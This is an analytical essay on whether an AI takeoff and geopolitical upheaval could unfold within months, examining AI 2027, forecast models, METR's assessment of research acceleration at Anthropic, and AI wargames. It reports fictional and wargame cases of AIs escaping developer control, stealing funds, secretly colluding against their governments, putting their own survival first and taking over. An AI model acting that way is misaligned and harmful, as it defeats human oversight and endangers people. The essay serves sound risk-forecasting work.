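# How Plausible Are Scenarios in Which an AI Takeoff and Geopolitical Upheaval Happen Within Months?

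## What the fast scenarios say happens, and when

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Many takeoff forecasts cover only the technology. A few also describe the politics, with governments taking control of AI companies, the United States and China coming close to war, and a treaty or a catastrophe following. A compressed scenario is a forecast that covers both, is written as a story, and has the AI transformation and the political change happen within months.

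The best-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, put online on April 3, 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the team's drafts to make them readable. In one of the story's two endings, AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, humans keep control of AI, and the Chinese government falls around 2030.

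### What a scenario forecast is

A scenario forecast is a dated story with actors, numbers and decisions, in which each episode has to follow from the one before. Most forecasts instead attach a probability or a date to a single event. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the first period of *AI 2027*, up to mid-2025, then asked what would happen next, and repeated this until they reached the end. They scrapped the draft and started again several times. They also drew on comments from more than 100 readers and on about 25 tabletop exercises, which are wargames played by discussion, with people taking the roles of governments and companies.

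The method gives up some likelihood to gain detail. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview with a co-author, Lifland says the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. On the big questions, such as how far governments get involved, they tried to write down what they thought most likely, but they had to fill in the particulars. Lifland recalls giving the specific goals that the AIs end up with in the story a chance of perhaps 10 or 20 percent.

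He also points out that a story built only from likely steps is too uneventful to be likely as a whole. If each month carries a 3 percent chance of some wild event, a writer who always picks the most likely next month will never include one, yet the chance of at least one over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52 percent. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* still has too few such events.

A long story is also hard to change. When the team began writing in early 2024, one American company seemed to be ahead, so they gave the story a single clear leader. By publication the race looked closer, but a change would have rippled through every chapter, and they left it. The same went for the dates. Lifland says that moving the takeoff to 2028 or 2029, or making it half as fast, would have meant a great deal of rewriting. (The group has since published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, which is more a recommendation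 than a prediction.)

### Superintelligence and the progress multiplier

Superintelligence means AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland defines "much better" as a gap between the AI and the best human that is twice the gap between the best human and the median one. An earlier milestone is the automated coder, which is reached when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *AI 2027* uses a somewhat stricter milestone, the superhuman coder, which can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but faster and cheaply enough for the company to run many copies. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

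The plot of AI 2027 depends on the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than it would with humans alone. AI 2027 puts the multiplier at 1.5 in early 2026, meaning a company does in one week the research that would otherwise take a week and a half. The multiplier accounts for everything that holds research up, such as waiting for experiments to finish, so it rises much more slowly than the raw amount of labour. In March 2027 the leading company, a fictional firm called OpenBrain, has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times human speed, but its multiplier is only 4.

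The multiplier also covers only algorithms, meaning better ways of turning computing power into performance. The authors attribute about half of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to growth in computing power, which AI research help does not speed up in the short run. If the multiplier is *m* and the halves are equal, overall progress speeds up by a factor of (*m* + 1)/2, which is 5.5 for a multiplier of 10 and 13 for a multiplier of 25.

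A high multiplier also doesn't remove any limits, but AIs would reach them sooner. If human researchers would have run into diminishing returns after five to ten years, AIs with a multiplier of 100 would run into them after roughly 18 to 37 days.

This speedup matters politically because it makes a short lead more important. In August 2027 the fictional Chinese company, DeepCent, is two months behind OpenBrain. A two-month gap would matter little in most arms races, but at a multiplier of 25 it equals 50 months of algorithmic research by unaided humans. The American officials in the story are therefore afraid of losing a lead of about four years, and the Chinese officials fear they will never catch up.

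### The political calendar of *AI 2027*

The politicians in the story do fairly little until the summer of 2027. The Pentagon starts buying from OpenBrain in late 2026, but procurement is slow. In February 2027 China steals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) of one of OpenBrain's models. A staffer drafts a memo with options as drastic as nationalising the company, but the president prefers to add some security requirements to its contract.

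In August, the White House grasps what is happening. The multiplier is now 25 in the United States and 10 in China. Officials tighten export controls on chips and wiretap OpenBrain's employees. They also draw up plans they hope not to use, including seizing rival companies' data centres and launching military strikes on Chinese ones. Diplomats begin to consider what an AI arms control treaty might contain.

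In October a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* an internal memo warning that OpenBrain's newest system may be misaligned, that is, pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House sets up an oversight committee of officials and company leaders. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using the system in the race ending, and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending.

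| Date | Slowdown ending | Race ending |
|---|---|---|
| August 2027 | White House grasps the pace of AI research | Same |
| October 2027 | Leak, oversight committee, 6–4 vote to slow down | Leak, oversight committee, 6–4 vote to continue |
| November 2027 | President merges most US AI computing power into one project | US refuses a Chinese offer of a pause treaty |
| December 2027 | US and China weigh a deal and make none | Superintelligence |
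| April 2028 | Superintelligence | AIs spread through government and the economy |
| July 2028 | US and China agree a treaty | Arms build-up under way |
| August 2028 | Both sides begin replacing their AI chips, a job of several months | Arms build-up continues |
| 2029 | Robots and new technologies transform daily life | US and China agree to end the build-up |
| 2030 | Chinese government falls; a US-led world government forms | AI takeover; almost everyone dies |

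### What moves in months and what does not

Even in this story, events move at different speeds. AI goes from superhuman coder to superintelligence in nine months in the race ending and thirteen in the slowdown ending. American domestic politics moves faster. The AI companies merge three months after the White House wakes up to AI, and the leak, the new committee and its decisive vote all come within a single month.

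The government can act quickly in AI 2027 because very few people make the decisions. AI 2027 treats Congress and the courts as too slow and too deferential to stop OpenBrain, which leaves the president, his advisers and a few chief executives. In the November merger, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives him powers over industry, to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and sell most of their computing power to it. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent. The merger is quick because the other companies' leaders consent. They bring no lawsuits, accept token payments and receive places in the new project. In a note to the August chapter, AI 2027 concedes that the seizure would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the chief executives resisted. The forecast of a three-month government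 takeover therefore depends as much on a few executives' willingness to cooperate as on how fast a government can act.

The treaty takes longer, and attempts to reach one fail for most of the story. Diplomats start thinking about a treaty in August 2027. By December, in the slowdown ending, China is considering war if it cannot get a mutual slowdown. The two sides consider several designs, including a pause, a joint project and an international inspectorate, but choose none. Neither government wants to appear to be giving in, and neither believes that technical checks would catch the other cheating. In February 2028 the president rejects a compromise and chooses to try to outrace China. A summit in June ends without agreement because the Americans say China's AI is misaligned and the Chinese suspect a trick.

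In July, a bargain between the two countries' AI systems, both superhuman by then, breaks the deadlock. In the public version, the two sides together design a new AI whose overriding purpose is to enforce the treaty, along with chips that can run nothing else. Each country replaces its old chips under international monitoring. The treaty can work even if some old chips are missed, because once most of the hardware on both sides runs the new AI, a government that broke the treaty would first have to fight its own infrastructure. But the public treaty is a decoy for a private deal, in which China's AI has offered to betray its own government in exchange for a share of the resources of space. The same chips enforce that deal.

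In the race ending, the agreement comes in 2029, at least a year after superintelligence, and it too hides a compromise between misaligned AIs. Human negotiators don't reach a treaty by themselves in either ending. *AI 2027* describes no route to a treaty that doesn't depend on superintelligence, so a reader who doubts its date for superintelligence has no separate reason to believe its date for the treaty.

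Industry changes more slowly than software. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, special economic zones for robot factories appear in early 2028, and the bottleneck is physical because someone has to buy the equipment, assemble it and ship it. Lifland summarizes the sequence as an intelligence explosion in 2027 and an industrial explosion in 2028 and 2029. That is still extraordinarily fast by historical standards, but most of the visible transformation comes one to two years after the leap in AI capability, and the one great power whose political order collapses does so around 2030. *AI 2027* therefore doesn't support the claim that everything happens within a few months.

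### How sure the authors are of their dates

The authors are less sure of 2027 than the title suggests. It was their modal year, the single most likely one, for human-level AI to arrive. The mode can be well before the median, which is the date by which they think there is an even chance that it will have arrived. Kokotajlo and Lifland report in *Footnotes*, the notes that accompany the scenario, that the authors' medians at publication ranged from 2028 to 2035. This explanation was first in a footnote, but so many readers took 2027 for the team's central estimate that the authors moved it to the front page in November 2025. According to Lifland, the timeline matched Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, but his median had moved later by publication.

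The speed of the takeoff is as uncertain as its date. AI 2027 bases its account of 2025 and 2026 on extending trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. It expresses much less confidence in its numbers after that, because AI starts to speed up AI research and the trends bend. It calls the 2027 leap, from AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to AI that beats all humans at everything, roughly its median guess, and says the leap could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster. At those extremes, a year of the scenario would take about five years or ten weeks. At the slower pace, the seven months between automated coding and the committee's vote would become almost three years, enough time for a presidential election and a good deal of legislation. Lifland also calls slower takeoffs plausible.

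They are even franker about the later chapters. They write that guessing the strategy of AIs more capable than people is like predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player, and that the whole exercise is like predicting how a third world war would go.

These caveats are mostly about the AI. The team published supplements on computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security, with models and stated uncertainties that critics have since challenged in detail. It published no such supplement on how fast governments act or how long a treaty takes. Those dates rest on the team's judgement and tabletop exercises, which are weak support for the half of the story that concerns states.

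### Scenarios at other speeds

Other forecasters have reached very different timelines from similar starting points. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, contains five scenarios with two endings each. It distinguishes them mainly by whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop advanced AI, and by whether automated research makes capability grow fast or progress levels off. Speed is therefore a starting assumption that varies between scenarios.

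Their "Plateau" scenario has the lowest setting. Companies run out of good training data, and in one of the two endings a last giant training run in 2027 yields only modest gains and investors flee. Events have not followed this scenario, since capability climbed steeply through 2026. "Big AI" is more useful to compare with *AI 2027*, because in both scenarios AI has sped up research by about 50 percent by early 2026. Most of the difference in speed after that comes from whether the AIs are assumed to acquire research judgement. In one ending of "Big AI", the agents speed up engineering but cannot come up with promising hypotheses, their makers care more about selling products, and no intelligence explosion follows. In *AI 2027* the AIs do acquire that judgement, and the research multiplier climbs from 1.5 to 50 in under two years.

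The scenario called "Diplomacy" is the most relevant to treaties. In late 2027 an AI agent copies itself out of its developer's control and steals about $140,000 through scams and crypto theft before the company shuts it down. Although the sum is small, the incident causes great shock. The US president calls for a pause in new deployments, and a summit in Washington in early 2028 agrees to pool research money, but plans for an international monitoring agency stay vague. In February 2029 a leading company warns that it can no longer make its newest model safe to release. The American and Chinese leaders then use a hotline to make a limited deal that bars companies in both countries from publicly releasing more capable models. In the more hopeful ending, a full treaty with licences, audits and inspections follows only in late 2031, after a year of negotiation.

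In "Diplomacy", the treaty comes about four years after the incident. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, nine months pass between the leak and the treaty. The governments in "Diplomacy" are, if anything, more cooperative, but they have no superintelligence to bargain for them. Their leaders could settle the hotline bargain quickly because it required little of them and each side can easily see whether the other is releasing new models. The licensing treaty, which reaches inside companies and data centres, takes years.

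This comparison doesn't show that the slower timeline is more likely. The Centre for Future Generations chose its scenarios partly for their variety, so that policymakers could test plans against them, and did not rank them by likelihood. Both teams expect political shocks within weeks of an AI scare, but they differ on how fast the AI improves and who negotiates.

### The steps a compressed scenario needs

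A compressed scenario is a chain of separate events, and a fast link does nothing to speed up a slow one. Taken apart, the chain has seven links, given here with the time that *AI 2027* allows for each:

1. AI capability jumps from automated coding to superintelligence: nine to thirteen months.
2. A government understands what is happening and takes control of its AI companies: three months.
3. Rival powers come to the brink of war, or go over it: four months from the first American strike plans to China's weighing of war. No war breaks out between them in either ending.
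4. The rivals agree a treaty: eleven months from the first sketches in the slowdown ending, and well over a year in the race ending.
5. The treaty takes effect, and each side checks that the other is keeping it: several months for the chips. Treaties usually bind only once each state has ratified them, and in the story nobody stops to ratify.
6. Factories, robots and new technologies change the physical economy: one to two years after superintelligence.
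7. A state or a political order falls, or its people remake it: around 2030, some two years after superintelligence.

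## Whether AI capability could jump within months

*AI 2027* allows nine to thirteen months for AI to go from automated coding to superintelligence. Few technologies have changed that much so quickly, but AI can improve with little change in the physical world, because a better algorithm can run on chips a company already owns. The argument for a takeoff lasting months is that AI will take over AI research, and each improvement will then bring the next one sooner.

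### The feedback loop and its condition

When AIs do the research, every improvement in AI also improves the workforce that looks for further improvements. But ideas also get harder to find, so each improvement takes more work than the last. Progress speeds up only if the workforce improves faster than the work gets harder.

Forecasters put this balance into one number, *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. (Software efficiency is how much capability a company gets from a given amount of computing power.) Suppose that AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that research needs nothing but labour. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before, but the workforce is twice as productive. So each doubling takes *b* times as long as the last, where

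*b* = 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2

If *r* is greater than 1, *b* is less than 1 and the doublings come faster and faster, which forecasters call a software intelligence explosion. If *r* is less than 1, they slow down. Here is how long five doublings take, in months, if the first one takes six:

| Doubling | *r* = 2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 4.2 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
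| Third | 3.0 | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| Fourth | 2.1 | 6.0 | 10.1 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| Total, for a 32-fold gain | 17 | 30 | 44 |

At *r* = 2, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into about 20 months, so some limit outside the formula has to stop the process. At *r* = 0.8, there is no explosion, but software still becomes 32 times more efficient in under four years. These two values roughly match the AI Futures Project's estimates. The takeoff model behind *AI 2027* had a *b* of about 0.7, which corresponds to *r* = 2. The median case of the team's later model has a comparable *b* of 1.2, which corresponds to *r* = 0.8.

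### From automated coder to superintelligence

That later model is the AI Futures Model, which the team described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). It starts from a trend in AI "time horizons" measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of coding task it can complete at a set success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. The forecasters extend the trend to the time horizon they think an automated coder would need.

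An automated coder lets a company run its experiments sooner, but someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running. The model treats this judgement, "research taste", as a separate skill that improves until AI matches the best human researcher. At that milestone, called the superhuman AI researcher, a company no longer needs human researchers. In the model, AIs then improve themselves until they reach superintelligence or stall for lack of computing power. Taste matters most at this stage because chips for experiments are scarce. Choosing better experiments gets more out of each chip, but writing code faster adds little when the code has to wait for one.

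The team ran the model many times with different settings. In the median case, taste alone doesn't produce an explosion, since each doubling takes about 20 percent longer than the last. In 38 percent of the runs the doublings get faster, and in 17 percent they speed up at least as sharply as in the *AI 2027* model. Growth in computing power somewhat speeds up all these takeoffs.

With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26 percent chance that AI would go from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43 percent chance that it would do so in under three years. In December 2025 Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, raised these to 30 and 60 percent, mainly because AI might also speed up the design and production of chips. In August 2026 the team added to the model the time a company needs to train a new AI before it benefits from a better algorithm, which made the fastest takeoffs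 less likely.

Many of the settings are intuitive guesses, as the authors acknowledge, and Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on dates.

### How the dates have moved

Forecast dates have moved a long way, both earlier and later. With median settings, the main timeline model behind *AI 2027* predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the December 2025 model predicted one in December 2031. About two of those five years came from correcting the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The old model had left out diminishing returns, and a bug had inflated the help from early AIs. Another year came from counting the computing power that experiments use, which the old model had ignored. The remaining two came from lower projections of computing power and staff, and from new settings. These were serious faults in a widely read forecast,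 and the forecasters found that fixing them changed their views more than any new evidence about AI had.

New evidence then moved the forecasts earlier again. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the arrival of the automated coder was about 2030, and Lifland's about 2032. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved them to mid-2028 and mid-2030. New models had stayed on the faster trend in METR's time horizons, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because one model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

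In August the dates barely moved, but AI Futures Project added two methods of estimating them, one based on AI company revenue and the other on coding uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI. Kokotajlo put coding uplift at 2 and assumed that the gain above 1 doubles every five months. He thought an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Growing the gain from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date in the spring of 2028. The methods based on revenue and time horizons gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found the agreement encouraging, but the forecasters chose the settings for all three methods, and they concede that they might have unknowingly favoured settings that fit their existing views.

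### The November 2026 estimate

The largest change followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, interviewing employees and reviewing internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

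The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and models from all developers together give 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check that share because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers.

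In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted these findings into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. If that is right, the speed-up is five months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*. They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher will arrive:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
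| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising gain in research speed per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, if a software explosion is possible | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model runs that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

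All the authors now expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will at least match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50 percent chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

The six methods in the table are less independent than they look, because nearly all rely on METR's estimate or on data from Anthropic. If the true acceleration were 1.4 and AI accounted for the same share of it, the speed-up due to AI would be only about 1.3. The update also raises doubts about the AI Futures Model itself. In August, the model's most aggressive version gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up this large by November. A search for the cause reached no firm conclusion, so there is little reason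 to trust the filtered model's February date to within a few months.

### Whether computing power holds the loop back

The formula for *r* left out experiments. AI researchers test their ideas by training and running models, which takes chips, and a company can't speed up its chips by hiring more or smarter researchers. If experiments are the constraint, a huge AI workforce would spend most of its time waiting for chips.

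*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take about 10 times the labour if training compute kept growing at its usual rate. Because algorithms are only part of AI progress, they would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, or 2 to 3 times once Cotra allows for doubt about AI's share. Better algorithms require both labour *L* and experiment compute *C*. If the two matter equally, the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to √(*L* × *C*), so with *C* unchanged, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, which is 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10 because ideas also run out faster at the new pace. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12. On the same formula, making algorithmic progress ten times faster would take a hundred times the labour.

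Other researchers get different numbers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated in spring 2026 that speeding up labour fourfold would make progress 1.75 times faster, though the author thought the true labour speedup was only about 1.55 times. In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In every economic model he tried, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

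Some economists hold a strong version of the objection, in which extra labour stops helping almost at once. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the evidence from Anthropic rules this out, since extra labour has already roughly doubled the pace. The evidence doesn't rule out a later bottleneck, which he always considered more plausible. Some algorithms may also show their value only in larger training runs, which need more chips. Davidson now thinks an intelligence explosion is moderately more likely than before, but "far from inevitable".

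METR found that faster growth in training compute explains little of the acceleration, but Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks growth in experiment compute probably did contribute. If it contributed a lot, Anthropic's record is much weaker evidence of what labour can do without more chips. METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit are redacted, so the public evidence isn't enough to settle how much experiment compute contributed.

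If METR is right about AI's share, a shortage of chips has not stopped the loop so far. The shortage seems only to reduce the gain from AI labour today. It is unclear how much labour can still add at a multiplier of 10 or 50, which no company has reached.

### Few data points and flattering tests

Critics rightly complained that the early forecasts drew steep curves through very few points. METR's first suggestion that time horizons had been growing faster since 2024 rested on six data points, but results from later AI models confirmed it. *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year, compared with an earlier estimate of 7 months. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

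Whether time horizons will grow faster than exponentially is still in dispute. The AI Futures Model allows for this because an AI able to beat humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. A physicist commenting on the model at AI Futures Project objected that superhuman ability doesn't require an infinite horizon. Chess programs passed the best humans long ago and have kept improving steadily, but their ratings are still finite. The team replied that an ordinary exponential is a reasonable choice if one also lowers the horizon required for an automated coder. In December 2025, switching to an exponential delayed the model's date with Kokotajlo's settings by five years, to 2034, while using the recent faster doubling time brought it forward again to 2030. This sensitivity is partly why the team now gives more weight to coding uplift.

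A harder problem is that AIs may do better on tests than in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from test scores with those OpenAI and Google report for their own internal work. At an 80 percent success rate, the test-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The corresponding horizons from the *AI 2027* scenario were over 100 times too long, and in OpenAI's case the gap grew between June and October 2026.

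People's impressions of how much AI helps them are unreliable too. In a trial in early 2025, experienced software developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026), which ran the trial, thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026. But its follow-up is very weak evidence of how much, because of changes in who took part.

These criticisms also apply to the November estimate, because the index behind it consists of tests, so METR is right to limit its conclusion to well-specified tasks. But the evidence has since moved against the critics in one respect. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. A writer at Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, noted that the speed-up of research, the measure that matters most for takeoff, was at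 only 17 percent of the predicted level. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue at the leading companies, which depends on customers rather than test designers, had overtaken the prediction. By November, the speed-up of research was also ahead of the scenario, on METR's figures.

The gap between well-specified tests and general ability matters most in the last step of a takeoff, from an AI that is better than everyone at AI research to one that is better than everyone at everything. The AI Futures Model treats this step as one more research milestone and describes its conversion from research skill to general ability as very rough. Tadepalli argues that METR's evidence doesn't bear on this step at all. Other fields may need data that an AI company can't produce on its own computers, and collecting it could take years. This seems the strongest reason to doubt a takeoff in months,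 because it would still hold if AI research became fully automatic in 2027.

### Forecasters with later dates

Many forecasters have expected all this much later. AI academics surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every possible task, and 2116 under another definition of human-level AI. Their answers changed a lot depending on whether the survey asked how likely a milestone was by a given year or when it would reach a given likelihood. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the AI Futures Project took this as a sign that most experts hadn't thought much about the question. It also cited combined forecasts from the prediction sites Metaculus and Manifold, which then gave even odds of human-level AI by 2030.

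Recent track records favour the shorter dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done well. But 18 months of faster progress on tests is too little evidence to rule out a delay in the final step.

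The METR report has also changed views outside the AI Futures Project. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, now thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics.

### A takeoff inside a company

The short forecasts are all conditional. Since August, AI Futures Project has stated that its dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company holding it back. The dates estimate how soon the technology could arrive, so the odds that it will arrive that soon are lower than the forecasts imply. Slowing down is also no longer a fringe idea. While METR was still collecting its data, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow its work so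 that safety measures could catch up (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

Governments can react only to what they know about. According to METR, the acceleration at Anthropic began around October 2025. The first detailed outside assessment came out in November 2026, after the company had invited METR in. If that delay is typical, a nine-month takeoff could finish before anyone outside the company had measured it. The political developments described in *AI 2027* have so far lagged behind the technical ones. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. But the largest error was in public attention to AI, as measured by the survey the team had chosen. The team also saw no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects, which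 happens by the middle of 2026 in the scenario.

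## What wargames show about the speed of events, and what they cannot show

*AI 2027* bases its dates for government actions on its authors' judgement and about 25 tabletop exercises. In afternoon-long games of this kind, players have unplugged the world's AI servers, fired missiles at data centres and come close to a third world war. If players behave much as real governments would, that is direct evidence that politics can change within months. But someone also chose each game's clock, referee and starting date, and those choices may affect how fast events move.

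### How a game is played

The AI Futures Project's game begins just before the takeoff. One session, the *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* held by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, starts in January 2028, when a leading American company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee and codes as well as the company's best engineers. The players play the US government, China, the company's leadership, its safety team, the press and public, and the AIs themselves. Each player is supposed to do what that actor would realistically do, given what it knows and wants.

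A facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world. When two players' actions conflict, the facilitator decides what happens, and rolls dice if the outcome is uncertain. A turn takes about 30 minutes and covers one to three months of story time. A session lasts three to four hours, so it has at most eight turns and the story can cover no more than two years.

Some games have tighter rules about who knows what. In Intelligence Rising, the most thoroughly documented AI game, each team commits to its moves without knowing what the others are doing, and the facilitator then works out all the results at once. A team may find out only then that a rival spent the turn preparing to attack it.

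### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge developed the game Intelligence Rising from a free-form role-play and gave it structured rules in 2019. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. The games lasted almost 200 hours in total, or roughly four and a half hours each.

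In the 2019 rules, two teams play states and two play multinational technology companies. Each turn, a team can take up to two policy actions. It describes them in its own words, and they can be almost anything a real government or company might try. The team also divides its research effort across a "technology tree", a chart of which AI advances depend on which others. The facilitator tracks each team's budget and its "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power, and uses these scores to decide whether an action succeeds.

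Limiting each team to two policy actions a turn makes attention scarce, as it is for real leaders. It also means that the four teams together can take at most eight policy actions a turn, however calm or desperate the situation is.

Intelligence Rising is designed to simulate conditions that resemble a race to advanced AI among at least four powers, so the frequency of races in the game is not evidence of how likely they are in reality. Cooperation is more informative, since players can choose not to cooperate. International agreements and challenges to their robustness were recurring themes over the 43 games. The facilitators concluded that AI races are destabilising, that cooperation between countries is crucial to avoiding catastrophe, and that companies' interests are hard to align with those of their governments. Cybersecurity was often very important, and unexpected crises could change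 the course of a game.

They also mention the potential for rapid, transformative change in AI. But the designers drew up the technology tree, so the game mostly reflects what they already believed about this.

These findings come from a structured interview with the three senior facilitators, who had all helped design the game. An elicitation expert asked them what policymakers needed to know, which storylines recurred, and how their own views had changed. Their answers are good evidence of what players find hard, but much weaker evidence of how fast events would happen in the real world. Intelligence Rising is mainly a teaching game, and one of its two stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI.

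### The AI Futures Project's games

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* (June 2025), Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, describes an afternoon spent playing the AI in a wargame. About a dozen people took part, and their roles included a US president, a chief of staff and a single representative of the AI safety community. A member of the *AI 2027* team facilitated, and AI abilities grew at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. Dice determined the AI's values. Adler's AI would choose its own survival over doing right by humanity, though it wasn't evil. Adler points out that a human can't think up the plans of a superintelligence, so the AI in these games is probably less capable than it should be.

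*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post on the blog The Real AI, describes a wargame in Washington that went badly for the humans. The players included well-known AI thinkers and current or former government officials. When the AI went conspicuously rogue, the players shut AI down internationally and unplugged the servers. This took a few months of game time, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players had also switched off every other AI that might have been able to fight it.

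The blogger takes this as a warning about how dangerous a single rogue AI could be. The game is odd evidence about how fast governments move, because a few months is extraordinarily fast for an international shutdown. The treaty in *AI 2027* takes eleven months, even though superintelligent AIs settle it in the end. The defeat was also partly a matter of opinion. At the end, the players largely agreed that the AI would probably find some way to outmanoeuvre everyone, but they didn't play that part out.

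Another game resembled the plan recommended in *AI 2040*, with an American government that was more competent and more worried about AI than the organisers expect the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. But the AIs won easily in a game called "Optimal China", in which the Chinese government was the competent and worried one and the other players behaved as they expected their real counterparts to.

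One person who played in both games put the difference down to leverage. The United States has more computing power and more influence abroad. If talks fail, it can expect to win the AI race and live with some risk of an AI takeover, so when it proposes a pause, China will accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. In the first game, China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support it for fear of opposing the United States. In the second, China had little to offer an American government that wasn't worried.

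The argument about leverage is plausible, but it doesn't depend on the games, and their results add little to it. If the AIs had an even chance of winning each version, this pair of outcomes would still come up a quarter of the time. The second game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China very little time to act. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively. A game that began two years earlier might have gone differently with the same players and the same leverage.

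Other groups have adapted the format. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal-welfare movement met in Warsaw and played four rounds in three hours, starting from January 2029. In the game, China was rolling out AI-run chicken farms at home and in Africa, and vegan employees at an AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in farming. The strike worked until the organisers announced, after the second round, that American companies had built human-level AI. The employees were then replaceable, and the US government ordered the company to fire them. Campaigns that rely on slowly building public pressure had no time to work. A pause agreement between the United States and China soon collapsed, and by the last round China was stockpiling food for a war.

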